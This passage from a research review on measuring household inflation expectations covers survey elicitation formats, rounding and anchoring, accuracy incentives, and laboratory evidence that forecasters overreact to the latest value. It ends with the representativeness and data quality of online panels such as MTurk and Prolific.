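| Narrow cut-offs | The same with 45% and 55% | 1.48 |

The best-performing format, based on work by the economist Charles Manski, is also easy to build, since people only type five numbers. It took a median of 170 seconds, compared with about 200 for the quartiles and the balls and about 150 for the cut-offs. Leemann and colleagues left out workers who had failed an attention check, but including them did not change the ranking. A more important limitation is that they fitted a single distribution to all the answers in a group, so mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out. The best format for measuring a group therefore isn't necessarily the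 best for measuring one person.

The format also affected whether people looked overconfident. When the true standard deviation was 6.4 percentage points, the quartiles workers gave implied a standard deviation of 5.1, so they looked too certain. In the other formats, people generally appeared less certain than they should have been. A researcher who used only one format might have concluded that people are overconfident in general, or that they are underconfident in general.

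In *A Choice-Based Approach to the Measurement of Inflation Expectations*, Goldfayn-Frank, Kieren and Trautmann measure expectations without asking respondents for probabilities. A respondent first gives the lowest and highest inflation rates they consider possible, say 0% and 20%, then chooses whether inflation is more likely to be below or above 10%. If they choose "above", the dividing line moves to 15%. If they then choose "below", it moves to 12.5%, and a second "below" moves it to 11.25%. The procedure stops when the line moves by less than 1.5 points, so 11.25% is the estimated median. Repeating the steps on each side of the median gives the quartiles.

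A September 2023 survey on Prolific paid 811 UK residents £2 each and tested two versions of this method. One version allowed at most two choices for each of the three values. Other respondents used the New York Fed's ranges, centred either on zero or on the point forecast the respondent had just given.

| | Choices, at most two per value | Choices until precise | Ranges centred on zero | Ranges centred on own forecast |
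|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average mean forecast | 6.2% | 6.2% | 5.1% | 6.3% |
| Average uncertainty (points) | 1.5 | 1.4 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| Average probability of deflation | 1.4% | 2.8% | 13.3% | 7.1% |
| Correlation with point forecast | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Average time (seconds) | 108 | 110 | 117 | 122 |

The ranges centred on zero almost certainly made respondents seem more worried about deflation than they were. Only 4.9% of those who named a lowest possible rate chose one below zero. If the rest really considered deflation impossible, the average probability of deflation could not exceed 4.9%, but it was 13.3% among people who saw these ranges.

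It is harder to say which measure of uncertainty is right, because nobody knows how uncertain the respondents really were. Goldfayn-Frank and colleagues count the low figures from the choice method as an advantage, but respondents may name a lowest and highest rate that are too close together, and their later answers must stay within that range. Leemann and colleagues' quartile format made people look too certain, and the choice method also uses quartiles. The true figure may well lie between 1.5 and 3.8 points.

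An early mistake in the sequence of choices can also distort the final estimate. A respondent whose median is 8% should first choose "below 10%". If they accidentally click "above" and answer every later question correctly, they follow the path described earlier and end up with a recorded median of 11.25%.

Graphical tools are another option. *Direct Elicitation of Parametric Belief Distributions* has respondents name a minimum and maximum, then adjust the mean and spread of a curve with two sliders. In a representative US sample, mean forecasts were higher and uncertainty was much lower with the sliders than with the New York Fed's ranges, and respondents found the sliders easier. This agrees with the British results, but again there was no true value to compare the forecasts against.

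*Comparing input interfaces to elicit belief distributions*, by Crosetto and de Haan, measures accuracy against a known answer, because MTurk workers had to reproduce a target shape. They were most accurate, and most satisfied, when they dragged points of a curve with the mouse, rather than typing numbers, setting a slider for each range, or adjusting a ready-made curve with handles. Because they were copying a shape they could see, the result may not hold for respondents who have never thought about inflation as a distribution.

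### Round numbers and the heap at 50%

Rounding can bias the average forecast as well as add noise. In Drobot and colleagues' survey, 42% of unpaid forecasts were multiples of five. Suppose that everyone expects 3% inflation and that the same share of people round to the nearest multiple of five. Those people answer 5%, which raises the average to 3.8%. If everyone expected 2% instead, they would answer zero, and the average would fall to 1.2%.

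People round numbers when they're uncertain, but also because it's quicker or because a decimal place would seem pretentious. Analysts often treat round numbers as a sign of uncertainty, so Dovern and Glas (2025), in *Uncertainty and Rounding in Expectation Surveys*, examine the reasons German households gave for rounding their probabilities.

Answers of 50% are particularly hard to interpret. In 1999 Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin pointed out that people may use "fifty-fifty" as a figure of speech for not knowing. If 80% of respondents believe that a recession has a 10% chance and the other 20% answer 50% because they have no idea, the average is 18%, although nobody believes the chance is above 10%. Roth and Wohlfart's recession forecasts, whose median was 45%, may include some such answers.

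Dropping every 50% would also remove people who really think the chances are even. The Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans, has used a follow-up question to ask whether people meant equal chances or were just unsure. When a survey has no such question, analysts can look at a person's other answers, as Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari proposed in 2010. Someone who has also answered 37% and 82% probably means something close to 50%. Someone who only answers 0, 50 or 100 could mean anything from 25% to 75% when they say 50, and the analyst can use that whole interval in the calculations. The resulting average is then also an interval, which is less convenient than a single number but reflects the uncertainty in the answers.

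### Numbers seen earlier

Anchoring is the tendency of estimates to stay close to a number people have just seen. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, a rigged wheel of fortune stopped at 10 or 65 before people estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65.

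The numbers shown in an inflation survey are usually at least somewhat relevant to the forecast. Becker and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which mentioning the Federal Reserve's inflation target changed households' forecasts. People who had not known the target had good reason to change their minds, so the shift alone doesn't prove anchoring. Researchers can try to tell learning from anchoring by asking again some weeks later, since what people have learned should last longer than the influence of a number they have just seen. Andre and colleagues' slider raises the same difficulty because it started at the current inflation rate, which was both useful information and the easiest answer to leave in place.

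People forecasting a series can anchor on the last observed value. In the earlier example, where the series averaged 100, the best forecast after a value of 110 was 104. A person who starts at 110 and adjusts only halfway towards 104 will say 107. A person who does not anchor but believes the persistence is 0.7 instead of 0.4 will also say 107. To tell them apart, the researcher would have to vary how prominently the screen displays the latest value.

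Respondents can also anchor on their own previous answer. Becker and colleagues asked the density question before the point forecast for this reason, while the New York Fed asks for the point forecast first. The order made little visible difference to how consistent the two answers were. Among the 101 people who saw the standard scale in Becker and colleagues' survey, 62% gave a point forecast within the range of means their density allowed. In the same month, 58% of the New York Fed's respondents did so, although the two samples differed in other ways.

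Becker and colleagues recommend centring the ranges on a person's own forecast, which puts the earlier answer in the middle of the screen. This must account for some of the 0.85 correlation in the UK survey. It also means that a typing error in the forecast shifts the ranges. Point forecasts in that survey went as high as 40%, and a person who had typed 40 by mistake would have seen closed ranges running from 28% to 52%. It would be sensible to have respondents confirm an extreme forecast before the survey builds a scale around it.

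### Does payment reduce these effects?

The best evidence that accuracy incentives help is for rounding, which became less common in the 2024 inflation survey when respondents could earn a bonus. The effect on answers of exactly 50% depends on the details of the payment. Burdea and Woon found fewer of these answers under the binarized rule than under a flat fee, but Danz and colleagues found that showing people the exact payoffs moved their answers towards the centre.

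Paying respondents for accuracy seems to do little to reduce anchoring. Tversky and Kahneman reported that such rewards did not weaken the influence of a number spun on a wheel, and Enke, Gneezy and colleagues found that even very large payments in Nairobi had little effect on anchoring.

No experiment appears to vary the accuracy incentive together with the wording, response scale or interface. Becker and colleagues and Goldfayn-Frank and colleagues paid everyone a fixed amount, and Leemann and colleagues deliberately left out methods that reward accuracy. The effect of a bonus is hard to predict, because it should weaken the preference for the middle of the scale if people choose it without thinking, but gives them more reason to follow the scale if they treat it as a hint from experts. If the bonus depends on the probability assigned to the correct range, merging two ranges also makes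 the combined range more attractive to bet on, because it is more likely to contain the outcome.

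## What biases appear when the best forecast is known?

In *Overreaction in Expectations*, Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2023) asked about 2,300 people to forecast computer-generated series for which the researchers knew the best forecast. All but 204 were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants overreacted, meaning their forecasts moved more with the latest value than the series justified. The bias was stronger when the series was less persistent and when people forecast further ahead.

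### The basic experiment

Every series followed the process described earlier, with an average of zero and random noise whose standard deviation was 20. The best forecast of the next value was therefore ρ times the latest one.

The baseline experiment, run in February 2017, had 207 MTurk workers. The computer assigned each worker a persistence of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1 and generated a separate series for each. At a persistence of 0 the values are unrelated to each other, and at 1 the series is a random walk, which has no average to return to. The workers read that their series was a "stable random process" and saw its first 40 values as dots on a chart. In each of 40 rounds, they then dragged markers on the chart to forecast the next two values, and saw the next value and their score.

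Workers received $1.80 for taking part, plus a bonus based on the truncated linear score, which pays nothing for errors of 20 or more. Every 600 points earned $1. An optimal forecaster could expect about 2,800 points, or nearly $5. The workers averaged 2,004 points, or $3.34.

Not knowing ρ was only a slight handicap. An earlier version of the paper, *Overreaction in Expectations* (Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues, 2021), reports simulations in which a forecaster who estimated the pattern from past values by ordinary regression scored within 0.3% of one who knew it.

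The main measure is implied persistence, the persistence that people's forecasts would be right for. The researchers estimate it by fitting a line to the forecasts:

forecast = constant + implied persistence × latest value

If implied persistence is 0.45 and the latest value is 20, people forecast 9 on average. The table shows the estimates from the 2017 baseline and how much a person would lose from each bias if they made no other mistakes.

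| True persistence | Implied persistence | Average score per one-step forecast | Cost over 40 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 34.1 | 19 cents |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 34.3 | 17 cents |
| 0.4 | 0.77 | 34.6 | 15 cents |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | 35.4 | 10 cents |
| 0.8 | 0.91 | 36.4 | 3 cents |
| 1 | 0.99 | 36.8 | under 1 cent |

People adjusted their forecasts to the series they saw, but not enough. Their forecasts were almost optimal for a random walk, but for a series with no persistence, they forecast as if nearly half of each deviation would last. The pattern was similar for men and women, older and younger workers, and those with and without a college education.

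### What does overreaction cost?

The costs in the table follow from the payment formula. When ρ is 0, the best forecast is always 0 and the error is the noise, which has a variance of 400. A forecast of 0.45 times the latest value adds 0.45² × 400 = 81 to the variance, so the standard deviation of the error rises from 20 to 21.9. If the noise is normally distributed, the average score falls from 36.9 to 34.1 points. Losing about 2.8 points on each of 40 forecasts comes to 113 points, or 19 cents. The workers also forecast two steps ahead, so the total would be about twice as large if those forecasts had the same slope.

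Most workers would have gained less than 19 cents by correcting the bias, because their forecasts were also very scattered. The best-fitting model in the *Internet Appendix* (Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues) still misses individual one-step forecasts by about 22 units, roughly the size of the noise in the series. With that much scatter, a worker facing a series without persistence would average about 24.7 points with the bias and 25.7 without it. The bonus therefore gave workers much more reason to make steadier forecasts than to respond less to the latest value. Over 40 forecasts, removing the scatter but keeping the bias would be worth 62 cents, compared with 7 cents for removing only the bias.

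Workers also had little chance of discovering the bias from their scores. The score for a single forecast has a standard deviation of about 34 points, even for someone who always gives the best forecast. Suppose a worker used the biased rule for 20 rounds and the best rule for the other 20. The best rule would earn 2.8 points more per forecast on average, but the observed difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 11 points, so the biased rule would often appear to do better.

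Researchers could raise the payments, but this quickly becomes expensive. To make the 19-cent mistake cost $10, they would have to multiply the payments by 53, and an optimal forecaster would then earn about $250.

### Did higher pay reduce the bias?

Afrouzi and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with 204 MIT students of electrical engineering and computer science, all of whom had taken a statistics class. The students earned a dollar for every 240 points, two and a half times the MTurk rate. Their implied persistence was 0.56 when the true value was 0.2 and 0.86 when it was 0.6, similar to the MTurk workers' 0.62 and 0.85. Neither the higher rate nor the training had an obvious benefit, but students and workers differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pay.

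The researchers also told a random half of the students what type of formula generated the series, but not the average or ρ. Implied persistence in this group was 0.65 and 0.88. These small increases could easily be due to chance. If people overreact because they imagine hidden trends or sudden changes in the series, knowing the type of formula should have reduced implied persistence.

A later experiment tested the effect of pay directly. In 2021 the researchers had said they were avoiding such a test, partly because paying some people ten or twenty times as much as others might be unfair. To address this, they had each of 419 MTurk workers complete 40 rounds with high pay and 40 with low pay, in random order. Afrouzi and colleagues report that forecasts responded to the latest value by about 0.30 more than they should have in the low-pay rounds and by 0.33 more in the high-pay rounds. The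 difference could be due to chance, and, given the estimates, high pay is unlikely to have reduced the bias by more than about 15%. Average scores were also nearly the same.

This is good evidence about small changes in pay and weak evidence about large ones. The appendix doesn't give the two pay rates, but the workers' earnings limit how high the higher one could have been. Workers earned $4.12 on average for 2,984 points, about half of which came from the high-pay rounds. Even if the low-pay rounds had paid nothing, the high rate could not have been much more than a dollar for 360 points. At that rate, the 19-cent mistake would cost 31 cents. In the Nairobi experiment, a possible prize of more than a month's income hardly improved answers to other problems. That gives some reason to doubt that much larger payments would help, but nobody in that experiment forecast a series.

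### Why do people overreact?

Afrouzi and colleagues blame the effort of using older data. To forecast well, a person needs an estimate of the series' long-run average as well as its latest value:

forecast = (1 − ρ) × estimated average + ρ × latest value

The latest value comes to mind without effort, so people start by treating it as a guess at the average. They can improve this guess by going over the earlier dots, but that takes effort and they stop too soon. If the estimated average still moves by a share w of the latest value, the slope of the forecast is

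implied persistence = ρ + (1 − ρ) × w

When ρ is 0, implied persistence equals w, so w is 0.45. For values of ρ from 0.2 to 0.8, the estimates in the table imply a w between 0.52 and 0.63. This fits the theory fairly well, because people have the most reason to work out the average when ρ is 0, where it matters most.

Another possible explanation is that people misjudge the persistence, ρ. A forecast of the next value can't show whether they do. In the earlier example, the series had an average of 100, a persistence of 0.4 and a latest value of 110. A person who thinks the persistence is 0.7 will forecast 107, and so will a person who knows the persistence but thinks the average is 105.

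Researchers can distinguish these two people by asking them to forecast ten steps ahead. By then the current deviation should have almost disappeared, so the best forecast is 100. The person who misjudges the persistence multiplies the deviation of 10 by 0.7 ten times and forecasts 100.3, while the person who misjudges the average forecasts 105.

Afrouzi and colleagues collected forecasts for two, five and ten steps ahead, and found strong overreaction at every horizon. The researchers acknowledge that people may misjudge ρ, but no single mistaken value could explain both the short and the long forecasts, so this can't be their only mistake. In 2020, Afrouzi and colleagues raised another problem with the idea that people fall back on some typical persistence. That idea predicts underreaction to very persistent series, and they found none.

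In another rival theory, diagnostic expectations, people exaggerate whatever the news has made more likely. Their forecast equals the rational forecast plus a multiple of its latest change. If ρ is 0.6 and the series jumps from 0 to 10, the rational forecast rises from 0 to 6. With the multiple of 0.34 that Afrouzi and colleagues estimated, people would forecast 6 + 0.34 × 6 = 8.0. But if ρ is 0, the same jump leaves the rational forecast at 0, so the theory predicts no overreaction, whereas the experiment found the most overreaction in this case.

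*Overreaction and Diagnostic Expectations in Macroeconomics* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2022) argues that overreaction can explain booms and busts in stock prices, credit and investment. The experiment doesn't contradict this broader claim, but it suggests that the paper's formula leaves out something people do when there is no real pattern to exaggerate.

The effort theory reproduces the slopes in the table better than the alternatives, but it predicts individual one-step forecasts no better than a much older rule that averages the latest value with the person's previous forecast. The mean squared errors are 496.0 for the theory and 495.7 for the older rule.

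### Directing attention away from the latest value

If people overreact because the latest value dominates their thinking, changing what they look at should reduce the overreaction. In March 2021, Afrouzi and colleagues drew a red line at zero on some workers' charts and had others click on the value from ten rounds earlier before each forecast. In the comparison group, the response of next-value forecasts to the latest value was 0.15 higher than it should have been. This excess was 0.03 with the red line and zero with the click. For forecasts two steps ahead, the excess was 0.21 in the comparison group, zero with the red line and 0.10 with the click.

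The near-complete removal of overreaction in these results may be overstated, because the averages include people who were forecasting random walks. Random walks wander far from zero, so they carry a lot of weight in the calculation, and people forecasting them hardly overreacted to begin with. If the red line drew their forecasts towards zero, it introduced a new bias that would appear as an improvement in the average. A comparison without the random walks would be more convincing.

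A later experiment, which did leave out the random walks from its analysis, told some workers that the long-run average was zero. The excess response fell from 0.33 to 0.23, or to 0.26 after adjusting for each person's general optimism. Neither reduction is clearly distinguishable from chance. If people overreacted only because they didn't know the average, telling them should have eliminated the overreaction. They may have read the number and not used it. The effort theory could explain that, but it would then be hard to distinguish from ordinary anchoring on the latest value.

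### Forecasters who know the whole formula

In *Overreaction in Expectations under Signal Extraction* (2025, revised July 2026), Duffy, Hanaki and Yoo gave participants every detail of the series. They recruited 124 students at the University of Osaka and assigned 31 to each of four groups. The series had an average of 75, noise with a standard deviation of 3, and a persistence of either 0 or 0.6. The exact formula stayed on the screen, and participants had to answer questions about it correctly before starting.

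In each of 40 periods, the students forecast the current value, which they had not yet seen, and the next one. Half of the students first received a private signal equal to the current value plus noise that differed by person. The researchers paid for one randomly chosen forecast of each type. An exact forecast earned 1,500 yen, and an error of one unit halved the payment.

In the table, implied persistence is how closely students' forecasts of the next value followed their forecasts of the current one. The other columns show how forecast errors related to the latest revision. A negative number there means forecasts had moved too far, and a positive number means they had not moved far enough.

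| Group | Implied persistence | Individual forecasts | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence 0, no signal | 0.64 | −0.68 | −0.93 |
| Persistence 0.6, no signal | 0.76 | −0.38 | −0.46 |
| Persistence 0, signal | 0.54 | −0.31 | +0.65 |
| Persistence 0.6, signal | 0.68 | −0.32 | +0.76 |

In the first row, persistence was 0, and the formula on the screen showed that every value was 75 plus noise. Without a signal, the best possible forecast was always 75. Yet 29 of the 30 students in the analysis forecast as if deviations from 75 would partly last. Scatter can make the revision measure negative even without a bias, but it less obviously explains the high implied persistence.

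Diagnostic expectations again can't explain the bias when persistence is 0, because they predict none there. Trusting private signals too much can't fully explain it either, because students without signals overreacted too. Duffy and colleagues favour what they call overpersistence, the belief that deviations last longer than they do. They studied 55 students with signals whose individual forecasts overreacted, and attribute the bias at least partly to overpersistence in 80% of them and only to overconfidence in the signal in 13%. These shares are rough, because the researchers counted any estimate above the correct value, however slightly, as a sign of the bias.

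Duffy and colleagues' conclusion seems to contradict that of Afrouzi and colleagues, who argued that misjudged persistence isn't enough to explain the bias. Duffy and colleagues cite as evidence that the students' forecasts implied a long-run average very close to 75. But someone whose idea of the average drifts up and down with the latest value would produce the same result, since the drifts cancel out over many rounds. The experiment also asked only about the current and next values, so it produced no distant forecasts that could separate the two explanations. The stronger argument against the effort theory is that these students didn't need to estimate the average from old data, because it followed directly from the numbers on the screen.

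The last column of the table shows that a group can underreact while its members overreact. The signal's noise had the same standard deviation as the noise in the series, so students should have moved halfway from their existing forecast to the signal. Suppose the true value is 6 above what everyone expected. The signals will also average about 6 above that expectation, so students should raise their forecasts by about 3 on average. Students who trust their signals too much might raise theirs by 4. Each of them has overreacted to a noisy signal, but the noise cancels out across the group, leaving the median 2 too low. A researcher who saw only the median would conclude that people respond too little to news.

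All the students faced the same sequence of values, so the results for the median come from a single run of 40 periods. The individual results are more reliable because almost every student with a signal showed the same pattern.

### When forecasts change the outcome

In these experiments, the participants' forecasts could not affect the series, whereas expectations about inflation or share prices can help cause or prevent what people expect. For example, a central bank that expects high inflation will usually act to reduce it.

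Linta (2026), in *Overreaction in Expectations with Endogenous Feedback*, studied the second kind of feedback with 143 people, mostly undergraduates, in a laboratory in Toulouse. Some forecast an ordinary generated series alone. Others worked in groups of six, and half of the group's average forecast was subtracted from the next value to appear:

new value = ρ × previous value − 0.5 × group's average forecast + noise

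Participants forecast the value two steps after the latest one shown. They knew that higher forecasts would lower the series, but not by how much. Linta measured how much more the forecasts responded to the latest value shown than the outcomes did.

| | Persistence 0 | Persistence 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| Negative feedback | 0.49 | 0.20 |

Feedback reduced overreaction by about a quarter when persistence was 0, but made no clear difference when it was 0.9. Linta argues that the reduction must come from a change in how people forecast. If they had ignored the feedback and kept forecasting high values after high values, their forecasts would have pushed the outcomes down and made the measured errors larger.

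The reduction of 0.15 is about twice its standard error of 0.07, but the true uncertainty is probably greater. The calculation treats the 36 people in the feedback condition as separate cases, although they formed only six groups and the members of each group watched and influenced the same series.

Feedback also makes the best forecast depend on what the other five people will say. If they all overreact to a high value, their forecasts will lower the outcome, so a person who expects this should forecast a lower number than would be best in a group of perfect forecasters. Researchers therefore have to choose whether to compare forecasts with what a fully rational group would say or with what happened in the actual group.

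In asset markets, feedback often works in the opposite direction, since people who expect a higher price buy and drive the price up. Anufriev, Neunhoeffer and Tuinstra (2024), in *Time pressure reduces financial bubbles*, found that prices in an experiment with this kind of feedback were steadier and closer to their fundamental value when participants had less time. Under high time pressure, people used simple rules that adjusted their forecasts gradually. With more time, they extrapolated price movements, which helped to create bubbles. Accuracy incentives also tend to make people spend longer on their forecasts, but the extra thought helps only if it leads to a better rule.

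### Series that keep growing

When a series grows exponentially, people's forecasts are often far too low. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to extrapolate series such as 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, in which each number is about 2.7 times the previous one. Five steps later, this series passes 20,000. It was not unusual for two-thirds of the participants to give answers below a tenth of the correct value, and explaining exponential growth to them did not help.

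Few of the paid experiments on generated series deal with growth. In the list of earlier forecasting experiments that Afrouzi and colleagues compiled, the only study of an exponentially growing series tested 77 people and did not pay them for accuracy. In a 2016 study, the economists Matthew Levy and Joshua Tasoff offered accuracy incentives to a representative sample of the US population. They estimated that about a third of people ignored compounding completely. Such a person would expect $100 growing at 10% a year to reach $200 after ten years, rather than the correct $259. Because people can calculate the answers to these questions, the study measures arithmetic mistakes more than forecasts of an uncertain series. Still, the result makes it unlikely that people underestimate growth only because nobody pays them to be careful.

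People stay too close to the latest value both when they overreact and when they underestimate growth, though the two biases may seem like opposites. If a series has no persistence, an average of 0 and a latest value of 20, the best forecast is a fall of 20. With their implied persistence of 0.45, the MTurk workers would forecast a fall of only 11. Economists call this overreaction because it gives too much weight to the latest value. If a series has grown by 10% a step and reached 133, it should reach about 345 after ten more steps. Someone who just keeps adding the latest increase of about 12 will forecast about 254.

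Anchoring on the latest value would explain both mistakes, but it can't explain all forecasts of trends. Nigel Harvey and Stian Reimers found in 2013 that people usually flattened trends but made shallow ones steeper. People who start from the latest value and adjust too little would flatten shallow trends too. Harvey and Reimers concluded that people partly expect a new series to behave like the ones they know from everyday life. If so, the size and even the direction of the bias depend on which series the researcher shows.

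The truncated linear score would be a poor way to encourage better forecasts of growth. If errors of 20 or more earn nothing, then when the outcome is 345, a respondent who forecasts 254 earns no more than one who forecasts 150, even though the error is less than half as large.

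## Whom do online panels represent, and how good are their answers?

Most of the people paid to forecast computer-generated series were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), and most of those who earned bonuses for inflation forecasts were members of Prolific. They chose to join these sites and chose which studies to take, so a bias in their forecasts could be specific to people who answer surveys for money rather than common to everyone.

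### How people enter a panel

Prolific members see a list of studies, with the task, expected time and pay for each, and pick the ones they want. MTurk worked the same way, and its main filter was the share of a worker's past tasks that clients had approved. Cohen, Lempert and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation across six online recruitment platforms*, point out that this filter was weak because academic researchers usually have to pay everyone who finishes, whatever the quality of their answers. A careless worker could therefore keep a high approval rate for years.

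Prolific had 101,954 active members in the United States, about one American adult in 2,600, when *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated but Routinely Approved* (2026) compared its survey sample with the pool. The people who take a particular study aren't a random draw from the pool either. That survey's sample underrepresented members with fewer than 100 approved submissions in the US, Britain and Canada.

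Marketplace panels such as Lucid, Prime Panels and Qualtrics approach people who have already signed up with a panel company. The researcher orders a sample, and several suppliers bid to fill it, so two orders from the same company may draw on different sources. Jerit and Barabas (2023) describe the "router", software that sends willing panelists to surveys for which they will probably qualify. The company sets the reward, which may be cash, a gift card or air miles. This makes accuracy incentives awkward, because they require paying each respondent a different amount, sometimes a year later.

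People can join a probability panel only if they are invited. The organisers typically draw names or addresses at random from a register and send invitations by post or other offline means (*Survey Experience and Nonresponse in an Online Probability Panel*, 2025). Most members then answer online, while people without internet access can usually answer on paper or by phone. KnowledgePanel, a large American panel, instead gives them internet access (Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix, *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, 2018). The New York Fed's survey leaves out households without internet access. Probability panels cost much more than opt-in panels, and they still miss the many people who ignore the invitation.

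### Who the respondents are

Very few MTurk workers were older people. Snowberg and Yariv (2021), in *Testing the Waters*, gave the same paid survey to nearly all the undergraduates at one university, a representative sample of Americans and a sample of MTurk workers. They report in their appendix that 1% of the MTurk workers were 65 or over, compared with 13% of the representative sample, and that 2% were retired, compared with 18%. People over 65 at the time had been adults during the high inflation of the 1970s, and a sample with almost none of them provides little evidence of what they expect.

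The MTurk workers were also poorer, with 32% reporting an income below $20,000, against 17% of the representative sample. Only 10% of the workers had no education beyond high school, against 20% of the representative sample. But even the representative sample was unusually well educated, as 47% had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with a little over a third of American adults.

*Data quality in online human-subjects research* (Douglas, Ewell and Brauer, 2023) compared five sources of respondents, with about 500 Americans from each. One source, CloudResearch's toolkit, recruited from MTurk but screened out suspicious accounts. On MTurk, CloudResearch and Prolific, the study admitted only people with at least 100 completed surveys and a 95% approval rate.

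| | MTurk | CloudResearch | Prolific | Qualtrics | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average age | 39 | 42 | 37 | 64 | 19 |
| Women | 36% | 51% | 68% | 67% | 62% |
| Four-year degree or higher | 82% | 65% | 51% | 42% | 3% |
| Surveys in the past year (median) | 130 | 800 | 170 | 50 | 3 |
| High-quality respondents | 26% | 62% | 68% | 53% | 53% |
| Cost per high-quality respondent | $4.36 | $2.00 | $1.90 | $8.17 | $0 |

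Douglas and colleagues compare these ages with a national average of 38, but that figure includes children. The average American adult is in their late forties, so the MTurk and Prolific samples were about ten years too young and the Qualtrics sample more than fifteen years too old. The researchers had not asked Qualtrics to balance the sample by age.

These groups' numeracy is harder to judge because studies use different tests. Among the MTurk workers, 98% could multiply three by four, but in Burdea and Woon's experiment on the same site, 18% got all six simple probability questions wrong. Older members may be unusually able for their age. Cohen and colleagues cite a study in which older MTurk workers did better at analogical reasoning and verbal fluency than older adults from a traditional long-running study.

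Respondents reported the survey counts from memory, but the typical Prolific member had clearly taken far more surveys than most people ever will. Experience can change forecasts. Gwangmin Kim and Carola Binder found in 2023 that repeat participants in the New York Fed's survey gave lower and less uncertain inflation forecasts than newcomers, probably because the first questionnaire drew their attention to inflation. A probability panel therefore also becomes less typical of the population as its members gain experience.

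### What quotas and weights can correct

Researchers commonly use quotas or weights to make an unrepresentative sample resemble the population. Researchers who use quotas stop admitting people from a group once it has filled its share of places. Those who use weights admit everyone and then count answers from underrepresented groups more heavily.

Suppose that 40% of adults have a degree but 70% of a panel's members do. Suppose also that people who enjoy working with numbers expect inflation to be two percentage points lower than other people with the same education do. People who enjoy working with numbers make up half of each education group in the population but 80% of each group in the panel.

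| | Share of adults | Share of panel | Average forecast, all adults | Average forecast, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 40% | 70% | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| No degree | 60% | 30% | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| **Everyone** | | | **4.2%** | **3.0%** |

To correct for education, the researcher gives each graduate a weight of 0.4/0.7 = 0.57 and everyone else a weight of 0.6/0.3 = 2. The panel's average becomes

0.4 × 2.4 + 0.6 × 4.4 = 3.6%

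An education quota would produce the same figure. Either method removes half of the 1.2-point gap. The other half remains because, at every level of education, the panel has too many people who enjoy numbers. To remove it, the researcher would have to measure this trait and know how common it is among adults. Unlike education, this trait isn't recorded in the census. Recruiting ten times as many panel members would make the 3.6% estimate more precise but wouldn't reduce the gap.

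Weights also make the average noisier. In this example, if forecasts vary equally in both groups, 1,000 weighted answers are only as precise as 700 answers from a balanced sample. The problem is worse when a group is nearly absent. In a sample of 500 with the same age distribution as Snowberg and Yariv's MTurk workers, five people would be 65 or over, and each would need a weight of 13. If one of them typed 50% instead of 3%, the weighted average would rise by 1.2 percentage points. These five would also be counted as if they were typical of older Americans, although few older Americans do paid tasks online.

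Pollsters can test their samples by asking questions whose answers they know from better sources. Pew Research Center (2016), for example, gave one questionnaire to nine opt-in samples from eight vendors and compared 20 of the measures with benchmarks. Inflation forecasts have no such benchmark because no official record shows what the population expects. The nearest substitute is the average forecast from a good probability sample, which has its own problems with refusals.

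The record on other questions favours probability samples. A task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research concluded in 2010 that opt-in samples are "generally less accurate" (quoted in MacInnis, Krosnick and colleagues, 2018, *The Accuracy of Measurements with Probability and Nonprobability Survey Samples*). A second task force found in 2013 that opt-in samples had often done well in election polls but that the evidence was less clear for other subjects. The pollster Gary Langer (2026) told the association's conference that opt-in samples still estimate population characteristics less well. Election polls may be a poor guide to inflation surveys, because party loyalty and past votes predict how people will vote, and pollsters can weight by both. Nothing researchers routinely measure predicts inflation forecasts nearly as well.

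### How the MTurk pool changed

A single site can supply very different people from one year to the next. Afrouzi and colleagues ran five experiments on generated series, four with MTurk workers and the third with MIT students. The first took place in February 2017 and the fourth in March 2021. The fifth must have taken place between their 2021 draft and publication in 2023, because it included a test of higher pay that they had ruled out in the draft.

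| | First | Second | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 207 | 128 | 734 | 1,022 |
| Graduate education | 9.7% | 14.1% | 23.2% | 34.5% |
| "Extensive" investment experience | 3.4% | 2.3% | 10.5% | 29.9% |
| Have taken a statistics class | 43.5% | 37.5% | 50.8% | 71.4% |
| Standard deviation of scores | 462 | 463 | 610 | 1,093 |

The last figure covers the 603 people in the fifth experiment who did the usual 40 rounds.

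The later workers did not forecast better than the earlier ones, although on paper they were much better qualified for the task. The average score fell from 2,004 points in the first experiment to 1,815 in the fifth, and the 25th-percentile score fell from 1,690 to 1,053.

These scores aren't directly comparable because the tasks had changed. Everyone in the first experiment did the standard task of forecasting the next two values. In the fifth, only 205 of the 603 people did that task, while 212 learned the long-run average beforehand and 186 forecast ten steps ahead and estimated the long-run average. The reported quartiles and standard deviation imply that some people scored more than 3,000 points, although even a perfect forecaster could expect only about 2,800 in the standard task. Some of the spread therefore probably comes from differences in what the tasks paid. Ten-step forecasts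 alone can't easily explain it, because a quarter of the people in the fourth experiment also made them and the standard deviation there was only 610.

The tasks can't explain the changes in education and investment experience, because those are traits of the respondents. Either different people had joined or more of them were making things up. The second explanation is plausible, because workers who claim more experience may qualify for more studies. Leib Litman, a psychologist who co-founded CloudResearch, studied MTurk accounts with a history of bad data between 2018 and 2023. His team showed these respondents pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English, such as an eggplant, and 96% gave the Indian name, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. These respondents also said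 yes more often than no. Litman also found people buying and selling MTurk accounts on Facebook.

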